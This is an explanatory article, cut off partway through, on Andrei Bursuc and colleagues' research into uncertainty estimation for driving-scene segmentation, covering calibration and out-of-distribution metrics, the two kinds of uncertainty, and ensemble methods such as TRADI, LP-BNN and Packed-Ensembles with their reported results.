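# Andrei Bursuc's research on predictive uncertainty for automated driving perception

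## Why must a driving perception model know when it is unsure, and about what?

Andrei Bursuc is a computer vision researcher who works on perception for assisted and automated driving, the software that turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the road. He is deputy scientific director of valeo.ai, the Paris research laboratory of the car-parts maker Valeo, and a research associate in the Astra project team at Inria, France's national institute for digital science. He finished a doctorate on video retrieval in 2012, then worked at Inria and the aeronautics company Safran before joining Valeo. AI-Pulse's *Andrei Bursuc* (2025), a conference biography, lists the reliability of neural networks first among his subjects. He has done most of his work on uncertainty with Gianni Franchi of the engineering school ENSTA Paris and Franchi's colleagues there and at Paris-Saclay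 University. Franchi is usually the first author, starting with *TRADI* (Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues, 2019), which presented the group's first joint method. Franchi and Xuanlong Yu share first authorship on two 2022 papers, one on a fast method and one on a set of test images. Olivier Laurent and Adrien Lafage led the work on compact ensembles, and Victor Besnier of Valeo led the work on a second network that monitors the first.

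Much of this research concerns semantic segmentation, in which a neural network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. For each pixel, the network computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. That probability, called the maximum class probability (MCP), is also the simplest measure of the network's confidence, but using it this way causes problems.

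### Silent failure

A network can mislabel an object unlike anything in its training data and still give the wrong label a high probability. Franchi and colleagues write in the TRADI paper that networks in this situation "fail silently". In their example, a network trained on images without plastic bags classifies one as a rock with high probability. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution (OOD).

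Part of the cause is the softmax function, the standard way to convert a model's scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the scores for rock, car and pedestrian are 6, 2 and 1, rock gets a probability of 0.98. The function only compares the scores with each other. It doesn't check whether the object resembles the rocks in the training set, and it leaves no probability for "none of these".

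In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) tested the obvious fix of adding a class for everything else. The extra class separated reliable from unreliable pixels less well than plain MCP on all three street-scene datasets.

In *The many faces of reliability of visual perception for autonomous driving*, slides for a tutorial at a computer vision conference in Paris, Bursuc (2023) described how an unknown scenario can lead a perception model to make a confident but wrong prediction, which then causes the driving software downstream to behave wrongly. He added that conventional engineered monitoring cannot cope with the complexity of the world by itself. In another tutorial a year later, *A Bayesian Odyssey in Uncertainty*, Bursuc (2024) questioned whether better models would solve this problem. He asked whether bigger models would be overconfident and whether they would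 generalise outside their training data. He also asked which data to add, if more data is the answer, and how to find the rare cases that are missing. He gave no figures, and his questions don't prove that scale will fail. But an engineer who wants to collect the missing cases first needs some signal of where the model is weak. Bursuc proposes using uncertainty estimates both to avoid mistakes on the road and to select difficult data for people to label.

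On the road, a warning goes first to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. The planner can slow the car, leave more room around the uncertain region or rely on another sensor. *Reliability*, valeo.ai's description of this research line, adds that in bad weather or when a sensor is blocked, the perception system can call an alternative system or the human driver.

How much a driver can do with a request to take over depends on the level of automation. Bradai (2025) explained the difference in a Valeo talk. At Level 2, the driver supervises at all times and bears full responsibility, and overtrust is dangerous because the driver is the ultimate fallback. At Level 3, the system bears responsibility within its operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for, and the driver becomes a "fallback-ready user". A Level 2 driver may therefore notice a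 failure even when the system gives no warning. A Level 3 driver may be looking elsewhere, and the system can request a takeover only if it has detected the problem.

Bursuc presents uncertainty estimates as only part of a safety case. In his closing slides for the Paris tutorial, *The many faces of reliability of visual perception for autonomous driving* (2023), he recommended several layers of protection, following the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every barrier has holes and the next covers some of them.

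A car also limits the time and memory available for estimating uncertainty. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MUAD*, a synthetic driving dataset for testing uncertainty estimates, list real-time speed and accuracy among the requirements for a driving network. Their images measure 1024 by 2048 pixels, or about 2.1 million in total. With 19 classes, a common number in driving datasets, one pass of a segmentation network produces some 40 million probabilities per image. Suppose a pass takes 20 milliseconds. A method that needs 50 passes in sequence takes one second, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 14 metres. Memory is also tight because the vehicle's processor must hold networks for other tasks.

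### Calibration and the OOD scores

A confidence of 0.9 ought to mean something definite. A network is well calibrated if, among all the pixels to which it gives a confidence of about 0.9, about 90% carry the right label. To measure this, researchers sort the pixels into groups with similar confidence, compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each group, and average the gaps with weights for group size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

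$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pixels in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose 60% of the pixels have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40% have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by seven percentage points. Both groups are overconfident, but we can't tell that from the ECE alone because the formula takes absolute values.

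A low ECE can also be useless to the planner. The network in the example gets 78% of its pixels right overall (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60). Replacing every confidence with 0.78 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the planner could no longer use confidence to tell which pixels to distrust. ECE also depends on the test data. In the TRADI experiments, Franchi and colleagues computed it over familiar and OOD data together, which is a harsher test than familiar data alone because the network has no correct label for an unknown object, so any confidence there widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

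For this reason the papers report a second family of scores, which measure how well an uncertainty value separates OOD inputs from familiar ones.

- **AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD pixel gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen familiar pixel. Guessing gives 50%, perfect separation 100%.
- **AUPR** summarises two quantities over all possible alarm thresholds: the share of alarms that are genuine, and the share of OOD pixels that set off an alarm. Higher is better, but the level for pure guessing equals the share of OOD pixels in the test, which may be very small.
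- **FPR95** is the false-alarm rate at a fixed level of vigilance. One lowers the threshold until the alarm catches 95% of OOD pixels, then counts the share of familiar pixels that also set it off. Lower is better.

FPR95 is the easiest of the three metrics to relate to driving, and its values can be worryingly high. Franchi and colleagues removed the labels for pedestrians, bicycles and cars from the training images of CamVid, a small street-scene dataset, then tested the network on images that contained all three. When they used MCP to flag unknown objects, FPR95 was 65.1%, which means that catching nearly all of those objects would also flag about two thirds of the ordinary scene.

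AUPR values from different papers can't be reliably compared without checking which pixels each paper treats as the class to detect and which it counts as failures. On StreetHazards, a synthetic dataset with anomalies on the road, TRADI reports an AUPR of 7.2% for a Deep Ensemble (a method explained below), while Besnier and colleagues report 98.3%. Their AUROC figures are close, at 90.0% and 88.9%. The AUPR gap probably arises because TRADI treats the rare OOD pixels as the class to detect, while Besnier and colleagues treat the much more common correctly classified pixels as that class. Besnier and colleagues also count ordinary misclassified pixels as failures.

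Calibration can improve while detection barely changes, in practice as well as in contrived examples. Besnier and colleagues included temperature scaling in their comparison, a standard correction that divides all of a network's scores by one constant, tuned on held-out data. On StreetHazards it lowered the calibration error, measured with a variant of ECE that uses adaptive groups, from 0.463 to 0.323, the lowest of any method they tested. FPR95 only fell from 65.5% to 65.3%. The correction brought the confidences closer to the network's actual accuracy on average, but made them almost no better for identifying the pixels where its predictions should not be trusted.

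A method can thus lead on one score and trail on another. Bursuc complained in the 2023 slides that academic peer review seems to reward bold numbers. He contrasted a paper that announces "We're SoTA!" (state of the art) with one that claims this only "most of the time" and lists its limitations. He suggested a possible remedy, a single score that combines several conditions and metrics. This would make weak results harder to hide, but someone would have to decide, for example, how much weight to give calibration relative to missed pedestrians.

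### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can be unsure for two different reasons. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and isn't removed by more training data of the same kind. For example, a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels is hard to tell from a cyclist, however many such figures the training set contains. Bursuc gives other examples from city streets: the boundary between two objects, road versus sidewalk, and a pedestrian versus a person on a scooter.

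Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge, and suitable training data can reduce it. It arises when a new class of object appears, when a known object is in a rare pose, or when the training set has few examples of some kind of scene. A moose on the road may be sharp in the image but still difficult for a network that has never trained on one.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. According to Bursuc, epistemic uncertainty is useful for choosing what data to acquire and for noticing that conditions have shifted away from the training set, while aleatoric uncertainty is useful for deciding when to fall back on a complementary sensor or a human. For example, a radar may well resolve what a camera cannot see in the dark, whereas more night images from the same camera may not. The total of the two uncertainties is enough to judge whether a prediction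 is likely to be wrong.

Fog shows how hard it is to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In the MUAD paper, Franchi and colleagues expect weather conditions missing from the training set to cause aleatoric uncertainty, and new classes or appearances of objects to cause epistemic uncertainty. Bursuc's later slides classify shifts in conditions as epistemic. Both classifications partly fit fog. Fog hides part of the scene, and training on more foggy images can't recover a car that is completely hidden. But a network trained only in clear weather will also misread things that remain visible in fog, and foggy training images would help with those. Bursuc calls the two categories idealised and notes that real data mix them. He adds that some communities dispute the word "irreducible" for aleatoric uncertainty, since better measurements could reduce it.

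One network's probabilities for a pixel cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present. An output of 50% road and 50% sidewalk could result from a blurred kerb or from a surface unlike any in the training set. The standard way to distinguish the two is to compare predictions for the same pixel from an ensemble, a set of networks that all fit the training data but differ in their weights. If the image is ambiguous, every member should spread its probability across several classes. If the training data did not determine the answer, the members may favour different classes.

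Entropy puts numbers on this. It measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: 0 bits when one class has all the probability, 1 bit when two classes have half each. Write $p_m$ for the prediction of member $m$, $M$ for the number of members and $\bar p$ for the average of their predictions. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

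The last term, the mutual information, is the total minus the members' average entropy. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more. The following example shows the values in bits for two members and two classes.

| Predictions of the two members | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
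| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, half and half, and therefore the same total uncertainty. In the first row, each member assigns a fairly high probability to a different class, and more than half of the uncertainty is epistemic. In the second, both members assign the two classes equal probability, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the third, both members label the pixel "car" with probability 0.99. If the pixel belongs to that moose, both are wrong, but the total uncertainty is close to zero, so the model again gives no warning. An ensemble can reveal what it doesn't know only where its members disagree, which is why so much of the research on ensembles concerns their diversity.

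According to Bursuc, a network's probabilities capture the ambiguity in the data, the aleatoric term, only if the network has sufficient capacity, training and data. An overconfident network does not meet these conditions. Nobody can check the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty directly either, because, as Franchi and colleagues point out, there is no ground truth for uncertainty. Datasets label what a pixel shows, such as a pedestrian, but not how unsure a network should be about it.

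Distances and positions need a different calculation, since they are numbers rather than classes. In the TRADI experiments on numerical prediction, each network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and training minimises

$$\frac{(\mu - y)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2$$

where $y$ is the true value. No annotator has to supply the variance. A small $\sigma^2$ makes the first term large whenever the prediction misses, a large $\sigma^2$ makes the second term large everywhere, and for a given error the sum is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the squared error. The network thus learns to output a large variance for the kinds of input on which it tends to miss. Franchi and colleagues then combine the networks' outputs as a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, and the variance of a mixture splits in two: the average of the predicted variances, plus the variance of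 the predicted means.

The same sum works for the edge of a box that a detector draws around a car. Suppose one network places the left edge at pixel 100 and another at pixel 104, each with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The aleatoric part is the average predicted variance, which is 9. The epistemic part is the variance of the two positions, which is 4 because each lies 2 pixels from their mean of 102. The total is 13, a standard deviation of about 3.6 pixels. Better training data could shrink the epistemic part, but the aleatoric part will stay the same unless the image gets sharper.

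### Where the several predictions come from

In principle, a Bayesian neural network (BNN) can supply the ensemble. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight, whereas a BNN keeps a probability distribution over the weights, with more probability on settings that fit the training data and agree with prior assumptions. To make a prediction, one draws several complete sets of weights from this distribution, runs the network with each and averages the outputs. Bursuc describes BNNs as easy to formulate but difficult to perform inference in. Computing the exact distribution would require summing over every possible setting of millions of weights. Modern BNNs therefore fit a simpler substitute, often an independent Gaussian for each weight. This doubles the number of parameters, because each weight needs a mean and a spread, and it ignores dependencies between weights. Franchi and colleagues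 noted in 2019 that such models worked only for medium-sized networks. Each draw of weights also requires another pass through the network at run time.

MC Dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is an approximation that requires training and storing only one network. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units of a network at each step. Gal and Ghahramani left it on after training, so that repeated passes over the same image give different predictions. These passes require extra computation, and Besnier and colleagues used 50 per image.

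The evidence on MC Dropout's quality is mixed. On StreetHazards, it did far worse than plain MCP in the TRADI experiments, with an AUROC of 69.9% against 88.7%. Besnier and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset, with 92.2% for MC Dropout against 80.8% for MCP. The papers used different segmentation networks, and Besnier and colleagues chose Bayesian SegNet, which has dropout built in. That fits a remark in the TRADI paper that dropout brings less to convolutional layers, the main component of image networks, unless the architecture is designed to accommodate it. The papers also count failures differently, so the choice of network may not explain the whole difference.

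The most direct option is Deep Ensembles, introduced by Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in 2017, which trains several networks separately from different random starts and averages their predictions. The networks reach different solutions because their random starts and the random order of their training images differ. In *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) judge that Deep Ensembles meet most real-world requirements except computational efficiency, because training time and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks. In their tests, a single ResNet-18, a small image classifier, has 11.2 million parameters and needs 0.56 billion multiply-add operations per image, while an ensemble of four has 44.7 million parameters and needs 2.22 billion operations.

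Deep Ensembles take longer to train for segmentation. On StreetHazards, Franchi and colleagues trained a single network in about 13 hours on one graphics card and a Deep Ensemble in 132. Compared with MCP, the ensemble raised AUROC from 88.7% to 90.0% and cut FPR95 from 26.9% to 25.4%. The gain was larger on CamVid, where FPR95 fell from 65.1% to 55.3%. An engineer can train the ensemble once in a data centre, but the car must run it on every image, and Besnier and colleagues call that computation prohibitive for real-time use.

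## How did the group make Bayesian networks and ensembles cheaper?

An ensemble takes time to train, memory to store and computation to run on each image. A method can reduce one of these without reducing the others. Franchi, Bursuc and their colleagues first reduced training time with a method called TRADI, and later worked on reducing memory and computation.

### TRADI: many networks from one training run

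Training changes each weight of a network in thousands of small steps, and engineers normally keep only the final value. TRADI also uses the path that led there. Franchi and colleagues treat each weight as a Gaussian variable and estimate its mean and variance throughout training with a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a changing quantity through noisy measurements. For the mean $\mu$ of one weight $w$, the filter assumes

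$$\mu(t) = \mu(t-1) - \eta\, g(t) + \text{noise}, \qquad w(t) = \mu(t) + \text{noise}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the training error with respect to the weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The first equation predicts the new mean. The second treats the weight's actual value as a noisy reading of that mean. Suppose the filter predicts a mean of 0.50 and training sets the weight to 0.54. The filter moves its estimate part of the way toward 0.54, perhaps to 0.51, depending on the noise assumed in each equation. A second filter tracks the variance in a similar way.

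Weights also vary together, and a full covariance matrix has an entry for every pair. For a segmentation network with 30 million weights, that makes 900 trillion entries. Franchi and colleagues treat different layers as independent and approximate the covariance of weights $k$ and $l$ by

$$\sigma_k \sigma_l \exp\left(-\frac{(w_k - w_l)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a weight's standard deviation and $\ell$ sets how quickly the covariance fades as the two values move apart. The formula assumes that weights with similar values vary together. Franchi and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and good results, and it is hard to see why it should hold in general. To avoid computing it for every pair, they use random features, a shortcut that gives each weight a short list of randomly generated cosines. Multiplying two weights' lists term by term and adding up the products approximates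 the exponential. To draw a new network, one takes the mean weights and adds a random combination of these lists, so a single training run can supply any number of networks.

The group's later work also uses the paper's two larger driving tests. StreetHazards has 5,125 synthetic training images and 1,500 test images with 250 kinds of unfamiliar object, including a rocket and a giant spider. BDD-Anomaly uses real street photographs, 6,688 for training and 361 for testing, and its unfamiliar objects are motorcycles and trains.

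On StreetHazards, TRADI trained in 15 hours 36 minutes, 18% longer than a single network, while the Deep Ensemble took 132 hours. TRADI's AUROC of 89.2% was between those of the single network and the ensemble, and its FPR95 of 25.3% matched the ensemble's. On BDD-Anomaly, TRADI trained in 21 hours 48 minutes and the ensemble in 189 hours 40 minutes. However, TRADI reduced FPR95 from the single network's 27.7% to only 26.9%, less than a third of the ensemble's reduction to 25.0%.

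Franchi and colleagues also tested whether tracking the weights worked better than disturbing them at random. For comparison, they made an ensemble by adding Gaussian noise to a trained network's weights. On StreetHazards, the noisy ensemble's AUROC fell to 57.1%, not far above guessing and clearly below TRADI's. On BDD-Anomaly, it scored 86.0%, the same as the undisturbed network, and TRADI was barely better at 86.1%.

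TRADI does not reduce the computation needed in the car, because each sampled network must process the image separately. Franchi and colleagues typically sampled 20 networks, or 10 for the small CamVid dataset.

Their next method detected unknown objects well but required even more computation. In *One Versus all for deep Neural Network Incertitude (OVNNI) quantification*, Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2020) train one ordinary classifier and, for each class, an extra network that only separates that class from all the others, so a system with 19 classes would need 20 networks. The confidence in "car" is the ordinary classifier's probability for car multiplied by the car network's probability. Unlike softmax probabilities, these products needn't add up to 1, so all of them can be low when an object fits no known class. On StreetHazards, OVNNI reached an AUROC of 91.2% and an FPR95 of 22.2%,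 better than the Deep Ensemble on both. However, the class-specific networks did slightly better without the ordinary classifier, at 91.6% and 21.9%, so the multiplication didn't help there.

### LP-BNN: shared weights with small variations

LP-BNN, short for Latent Posterior Bayesian neural network, reduces the cost of prediction as well as training. It builds on BatchEnsemble, a method that Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba had developed outside the group. All members of a BatchEnsemble share one full set of weights, and each member $j$ adds two short vectors per layer, $r_j$ and $s_j$. Its weights in that layer are

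$$W_j = W_{\text{shared}} \odot (r_j s_j^{\top})$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix $r_j s_j^{\top}$ has rank 1, which means that every row is a multiple of the same vector. For example, let the shared weights be 2 and 1 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, with $r = (1, 0.5)$ and $s = (1, 2)$. The member's weights are then 2 and 2 in the first row and 1.5 and 4 in the second.

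BatchEnsemble needs much less memory than separate networks. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so four separate copies would need over a million. BatchEnsemble adds only 1,024 numbers per member, or 1.6% in total for four members. But each member can only rescale the rows and columns of the same matrix, so the members tend to make the same mistakes. Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification*, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They divided the number of images that only one of two members got wrong by the number that both got wrong. The ratio was 0.98 for a Deep Ensemble and 0.59 for BatchEnsemble.

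LP-BNN raised it to 0.84 by making the vectors $r_j$ random. It learns their distribution with a variational autoencoder (VAE). In each layer, a small encoder network turns $r_j$ into the means and variances of 32 latent Gaussian variables. The method draws one value for each variable, and a small decoder network turns the 32 values into a new vector $\hat r_j$, which replaces $r_j$ in the formula above. Repeating the draw gives more ensemble members without further training. The vectors $s_j$ stay fixed after training.

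The small latent space also lets LP-BNN represent weights that vary together. Suppose one latent variable has variance 1, and the decoder multiplies it by 2 for one weight and by 3 for another. Both weights rise when the variable rises, and their covariance is 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. The usual BNN, with an independent Gaussian for each weight, would set this covariance to zero. LP-BNN doesn't need to store the covariance matrix, since the decoder implies it.

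The VAEs train together with the rest of the network on the loss

$$\text{prediction error} + \frac{1}{L}\left(\text{KL} + \lVert r - \hat r\rVert^2\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The KL term penalises latent distributions that stray from a standard Gaussian. The last term penalises a decoded vector that differs much from the original, and Franchi and colleagues credit it with keeping training stable. In a test with a small network on CIFAR-10, an ordinary BNN's training loss became infinite at three of five learning rates. This happened to LP-BNN only at the highest. At the lowest, where both trained successfully, LP-BNN was 64.4% accurate and the BNN 56.7%.

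Franchi and colleagues measured the computing resources each method used with DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network, on StreetHazards images. The table gives these as multiples of what one network used. Every ensemble had four members.

| Method | Training time | Training memory | Time per image | Memory at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADI | 1.18 | 1.02 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| BatchEnsemble | 1.31 | 1.11 | 2.67 | 2.18 |
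| LP-BNN | 1.33 | 1.11 | 2.71 | 2.18 |
| Deep Ensemble | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

BatchEnsemble accounts for nearly all of LP-BNN's saving, and the VAE adds very little overhead. The memory figures for the Deep Ensemble assume that all four networks are held in memory at once, which is unnecessary if they are trained one after another. LP-BNN does less well on time per image. It took 0.57 seconds on a desktop graphics card, compared with 0.21 for a single network. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 8 metres in 0.57 seconds. Faster hardware would shorten both times but would not by itself remove LP-BNN's relative slowdown.

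### The driving results, and TRADI's second test

The next table shows the detection results from the same preprint, averaged over three training runs. It also includes mean intersection over union (mIoU), the standard accuracy score for segmentation, which averages the overlap between predicted and true regions across classes. All values are percentages.

| Method | StreetHazards mIoU | AUROC | FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly mIoU | AUROC | FPR95 |
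|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, MCP | 53.9 | 86.6 | 35.7 | 47.6 | 85.2 | 28.8 |
| TRADI | 52.5 | 87.4 | 38.3 | 44.3 | 84.8 | 36.9 |
| Deep Ensemble | 55.6 | 87.9 | 30.3 | 51.1 | 84.8 | 28.6 |
| BatchEnsemble | 56.2 | 88.2 | 32.9 | 48.1 | 84.3 | 30.2 |
| LP-BNN | 54.5 | 88.3 | 32.6 | 49.0 | 85.3 | 29.5 |
| LP-BNN, group normalisation | 56.1 | 89.1 | 30.0 | 47.2 | 85.5 | 28.7 |

On StreetHazards, LP-BNN roughly matches the Deep Ensemble. The plain version has the lowest calibration error, 0.052 against the ensemble's 0.053, but it hardly improves on BatchEnsemble in detection. The better detection scores come from a second version that also uses group normalisation, which changes how the network rescales its internal signals. No other method in the comparison received that change, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the VAE.

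The Deep Ensemble has the best mIoU, FPR95 and calibration on BDD-Anomaly, but its FPR95 is only 0.2 points below that of plain MCP. None of the methods noticeably reduced the false alarms with this network and these anomalies.

TRADI had the worst FPR95 on both datasets, although it had beaten MCP on both in its own paper. One difference is that the earlier tests used PSPNet, a segmentation network that combines information from several image scales. Franchi and colleagues argue that this works like a small ensemble and hides what an uncertainty method contributes, and they suggest it partly explains MCP's excellent earlier scores. MCP's FPR95 on StreetHazards did worsen from 26.9% to 35.7% with the new network. But a weaker baseline should be easier to beat, so MCP's decline doesn't explain why TRADI fell behind it.

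The number of networks probably changed too. In the first test, the Deep Ensemble took ten times as long to train as one network, which suggests it had ten members, while the second test used four. An average over fewer sampled networks is noisier. The samples also seem to have been worse. In the BDD-Anomaly tests that Franchi and colleagues reported for OVNNI, still with PSPNet, TRADI's mIoU was 0.7 points below the single network's. With DeepLabv3+, it was 3.4 points below. A Gaussian fitted to the training path may have included more poor settings of the new network's weights, but several things changed at once in the rerun, so the cause is unclear. TRADI's AUROC on StreetHazards was still higher than MCP's. Its ranking of pixels therefore improved on average, while the hardest unknown pixels, which determine FPR95, became harder to detect.

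On CIFAR-10, LP-BNN trained in 26.5 hours, about half the Deep Ensemble's 52, but it was worse at detecting unfamiliar images and less accurate on familiar ones. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the ensemble had an FPR95 of 7.1%, LP-BNN 10.3% and a single network 11.5%. On familiar images, the ensemble was 96.7% accurate, the single network 96.3% and LP-BNN 95.0%. LP-BNN was better calibrated than the ensemble on images with added noise, blur and similar damage, with an error of 0.120 against 0.141.

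Franchi, Bursuc and colleagues (2024) published the journal version of the work under the same title. In the abstract, they call the results "competitive" across several metrics, which also fairly describes the preprint's figures.

### Packed-Ensembles: small networks inside one

Whereas LP-BNN's members share most of their weights, Packed-Ensembles keeps its members fully separate and makes each one smaller. Laurent and colleagues do this with grouped convolutions, a variant of the standard layer in image networks. A convolution takes a stack of channels, each a map of where some pattern occurs in the image, and computes a new stack. In an ordinary convolution, every output channel depends on all input channels. A grouped convolution divides the channels into groups, and each output depends only on the inputs in its own group. If the same division continues through every layer, the groups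 never exchange information, so one large network contains several independent small ones. A single pass runs them all, and the method averages their predictions.

Dividing a network into four leaves each part with a quarter of the channels, which may be too few. Laurent and colleagues therefore first multiply the width of every layer by a factor $\alpha$. With $M$ members and $\gamma$ further groups inside each member, a layer with $C_{\text{in}}$ input channels, $C_{\text{out}}$ output channels and filters $s$ pixels wide has

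$$M \times \frac{\alpha C_{\text{in}}}{M} \times \frac{\alpha C_{\text{out}}}{M} \times \frac{s^2}{\gamma} = \frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma}\; C_{\text{in}} C_{\text{out}} s^2$$

weights. The fraction $\alpha^2 / (M\gamma)$ compares the packed layer with the original one. With a width factor of 2, four members and no further grouping, it is 4/4, so the packed ensemble is the same size as one network. To check this on a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, start with the original's 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. Doubling the width gives 128 channels, or 32 per member. Each member has 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights, and four of them have 36,864. A width factor of 4 would make every member as large as the original network, which is a Deep Ensemble again.

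The method worked well when the original network was large enough for its task. With ResNet-50, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the packed ensemble was 95.9% accurate and had an FPR95 of 14.4% on house numbers. The Deep Ensemble scored 96.0% and 15.5% but had more than six times as many weights. With the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the packed ensemble's FPR95 was 57.1%, worse than the single network's 55.0% and the Deep Ensemble's 50.5%. Laurent and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 lacks the capacity to be divided this way.

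For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes, Laurent and colleagues had to use a larger packed ensemble. They raised the width factor to 3 for ResNet-50, which gave the ensemble 59.1 million weights, compared with 25.6 million for one network and 102.4 million for four. Its accuracy was 77.9%, barely above the single network's 77.8% and below the Deep Ensemble's 79.2%. But it was much better than the Deep Ensemble at recognizing pictures of textures as unfamiliar, with an FPR95 of 43.7% compared with 62.1%.

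Reducing the number of operations didn't always reduce the running time. On a graphics card using ordinary 32-bit numbers, a packed ResNet-50 took 180 seconds for one pass through the training data, while the Deep Ensemble took 145. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to grouped convolutions running more slowly than they could in theory. With 16-bit numbers, the packed network was faster, taking 51 seconds against the Deep Ensemble's 85. It also made predictions faster, at 3,406 images per second against 1,609, but a single network processed 5,718. The saving in a car therefore depends on how well its processor handles grouped convolutions.

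The Packed-Ensembles paper contains no tests on driving images. Laurent and colleagues also state that the approach "is not ready for deployment in safety-critical systems".

### The 2025 comparison on driving images

In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) later described a software library for training and comparing uncertainty methods. They used it to compare several methods on road scenes from MUAD, the group's synthetic driving dataset. They trained UNet, a segmentation network, with four members in each ensemble and ten passes for MC Dropout. The last column gives the largest share of pixels that a model can label with an error rate of 5% on those pixels. All values are percentages.

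| Method | mIoU | ECE | AUROC | FPR95 | Pixels labelled at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 71.6 | 0.5 | 81.3 | 57.2 | 96.8 |
| MC Dropout | 68.8 | 1.5 | 83.2 | 49.3 | 94.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | 64.9 | 2.7 | 83.4 | 48.0 | 92.8 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 71.9 | 1.9 | 82.6 | 53.0 | 97.0 |
| Deep Ensemble | 74.9 | 1.6 | 84.0 | 51.4 | 98.5 |

The Deep Ensemble is the best method overall. Packed-Ensembles improve on a single network by 0.3 points in mIoU and about 4 points in FPR95, with a quarter of the Deep Ensemble's weights. Lafage and colleagues suspect that the packed members are too small and suggest a width factor of 3, which would make the whole ensemble 2.25 times the size of a single network. BatchEnsemble has the fewest false alarms but the worst segmentation, so it would warn the planner about unknown objects more reliably while making more mistakes on familiar ones.

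Every ensemble in the table is worse calibrated than the single network. Lafage and colleagues attribute the Deep Ensemble's worse calibration to the altered images they added during training. Averaging several predictions tends to lower confidence, which helps an overconfident network but can make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

Packed-Ensembles did worse still when Lafage and colleagues applied them to a vision transformer, a newer type of image network that divides the picture into patches. On ImageNet, the packed version was 79.2% accurate, compared with 80.7% for the single network and 82.2% for a Deep Ensemble of three networks. It was also slightly worse than the single network at detecting unfamiliar images. The evidence that small members can replace large ones comes mainly from convolutional classifiers, and the result did not hold for this transformer.

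The library includes LP-BNN, but the driving comparison omits it, and TRADI is not in the published list of methods. So neither comparison shows how the group's two Bayesian methods would perform against Packed-Ensembles on driving tasks. All three methods require training from scratch, whereas *Make Me a BNN* (Franchi, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) builds the later ABNN from an already trained network.

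## Can one pass, or a network already trained, give useful uncertainty?

A car maker has to test a segmentation network thoroughly before putting it on the road. If an uncertainty method requires a newly trained network, engineers must repeat much of that testing. A post-hoc method avoids this by adding uncertainty estimates to the network they have already tested. A single-pass method saves computing time in the car because it runs one network once per image.

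A method can need only one pass without working on a network already trained, or the reverse. LDU, which Bursuc developed with colleagues, needs only one pass, but engineers have to train it together with the segmentation network. Their ObsNet and ABNN start from a trained network, but ObsNet runs a second network beside it, and ABNN averages several predictions.

### ObsNet: a second network that predicts errors

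ObsNet follows ConfidNet, an earlier valeo.ai method whose paper Bursuc did not co-author. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues added a small network to a trained classifier to estimate how far its answers can be trusted. The added network predicts the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If the classifier gives "car" 0.90 and "truck" 0.08 for an object that is a truck, the highest class probability (MCP) is 0.90, but the true-class probability is only 0.08. When the true-class probability exceeds 0.5, the classifier's answer must be right, since no other class can score higher. The true class is unknown on the road, so ConfidNet is trained on labelled images to predict this probability from the classifier's internal signals.

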